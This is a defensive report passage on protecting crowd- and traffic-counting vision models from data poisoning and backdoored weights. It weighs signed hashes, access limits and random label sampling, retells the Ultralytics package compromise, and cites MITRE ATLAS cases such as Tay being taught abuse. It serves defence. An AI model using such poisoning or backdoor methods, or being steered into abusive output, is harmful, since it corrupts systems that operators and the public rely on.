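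NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and possible mitigations but does not set requirements. It suggests that publishers of datasets scraped from the web publish hashes of the files, so that anyone who downloads them can check that they have not changed.

### What the controls would catch

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Deleting one dot from an annotation file changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash if a modern hash function is used. The publisher of a crowd dataset with 400 images and 400 annotation files could publish 800 hashes, one for each file. If someone later removed heads from 20 of the annotation files, a buyer who recalculated the hashes would find 20 that didn't match the published ones.

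An intruder who can replace the files might also replace the list of hashes. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the list and anyone can check the signature. But if a dishonest annotator deleted the head labels before the publisher calculated the hashes, all 800 hashes would match and the signature would be valid, because it shows only that the files have not changed since signing.

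The table shows how three controls apply to attacks at different points of entry. For the "random sample" column, we assume that a reviewer compares some of the images with their labels.

| Attack | Signed hashes | Access limits | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage seller hides a person who appears only when the image shrinks | No | No | Only if the reviewer sees the shrunken image |
| Annotator deletes heads before delivery | No | No | Yes |
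| Intruder edits the labels on the buyer's server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer publishes backdoored weights | No | No | No |
| Intruder swaps the weights on a download site | Yes | No | No |
| Partner agency sends a doctored update | No | No | No |

Access limits cannot stop an annotator or partner agency from poisoning the data, because both need access to do their work, but limits can reduce the damage. If no annotator can label more than 1% of the images, one dishonest annotator cannot poison 5% of them.

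#### How many images to check

Checking a sample is the only one of these controls that looks at whether the labels are true. The chance of catching at least one bad image depends on how many there are. If K of N images are poisoned and a reviewer checks n of them at random,

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned image, a buyer would need to check about 55 randomly chosen images if 20 of 400 are poisoned, as in the weakest rain attack on ShanghaiTech B. The number is about 86 for the 500 or so T-shirt frames among roughly 14,500 images, and about 1,950 for the attack that hid a person in only 20 of 14,041 images. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every false label on sight.

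Recounting the people in 55 crowd photographs takes a few days, which is little work for a city about to install a thousand cameras. A recount can't help a buyer who receives only a finished model.

#### Provenance records, supplier terms and retraining

A provenance record helps mainly after someone has found a problem. Suppose a buyer checks a sample of images and finds one with half the heads unlabelled. If the record shows which account labelled each image, the buyer can recheck everything from that account and retrain the model without it. Without that information, the buyer has to suspect the whole dataset. The record itself can be false, since a seller of poisoned footage can invent a camera and a date.

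A supply contract can secure the material the buyer needs for other checks. It could require the supplier to deliver the training images, labels and provenance records, and to give access to the model's weights and raw predictions. It could also let the buyer test the model in rain, in the dark and with people in unusual clothing before paying. A promise that the data are clean doesn't help the buyer detect poisoning, but it does let the buyer sue the supplier if the promise proves false. A supplier that used public data may be unable to make that promise truthfully.

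Each retraining is another chance to poison the model, so the buyer should keep the previous version and run both on the same recent footage. If the old model counts cars correctly on a rainy street and the new one misses most of them, drift is an unlikely cause, since it would normally make the old model worse. The buyer should then check the new training data first. The comparison can reveal a backdoor only if the footage includes the trigger and the old model does not already contain the backdoor.

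### The Ultralytics compromise

The best-documented supply-chain attack close to this field targeted Ultralytics, a software package widely used to train YOLO detectors. Seth Larson described the attack in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), written for the Python Package Index, which distributes the package.

In December 2024 an attacker proposed changes to the project on GitHub from branches whose names contained commands. An automated process ran the commands, which let the attacker corrupt a cache of files that the project reused to build releases. The official build process then put malicious code into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, although the public source code was clean. A few days later the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with an access token that the project had not revoked.

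The code downloaded a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. It did not alter anyone's images, labels or weights, so this was not data poisoning.

The Ultralytics incident shows how someone might get into a training computer without supplying any data. Code inside a training package could in principle delete bounding boxes as it loads them or change the training objective. Several of the strongest attacks on detectors need that kind of control, which seems more plausible through a compromised package than through a rogue contractor. Such a change would be harder to notice than a cryptocurrency miner, which slows the computer down.

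Users who had pinned their installation to an earlier version and its hash would not have received the bad releases. But a user who downloaded version 8.3.41 and compared it with the package index's hash would have found a match, because the index calculated that hash from the malicious file. Checking that the package came from the project's own build process would not have exposed the first two malicious versions either, because they did come from it.

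### The record of real incidents

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data of a working traffic, crowd or surveillance camera system. Researchers created all the poisoned counters and detectors whose error rates are known.

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, includes poisoning of systems other than video analytics. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to post abuse within a day of its release. In another case, someone uploaded altered copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site that security companies use to share samples, which caused harmless files to be classed as ransomware.

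In the catalogue's closest case to video analytics, two people in China defeated a tax authority's face recognition without any data poisoning. They replaced the live camera picture with video made from bought photographs, and issued about $77 million in false invoices. A practical attacker targeting a crowd counter would probably also replace the video rather than tamper with the model.

That may be why nobody has reported a poisoned camera system, though perhaps nobody has noticed one. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines these by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so providers would not have to report a counter whose errors only lengthened queues.

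An operator who replaces a faulty counting model could at least keep the old model and its training files. Without them, nobody can later establish whether an attack caused the fault.
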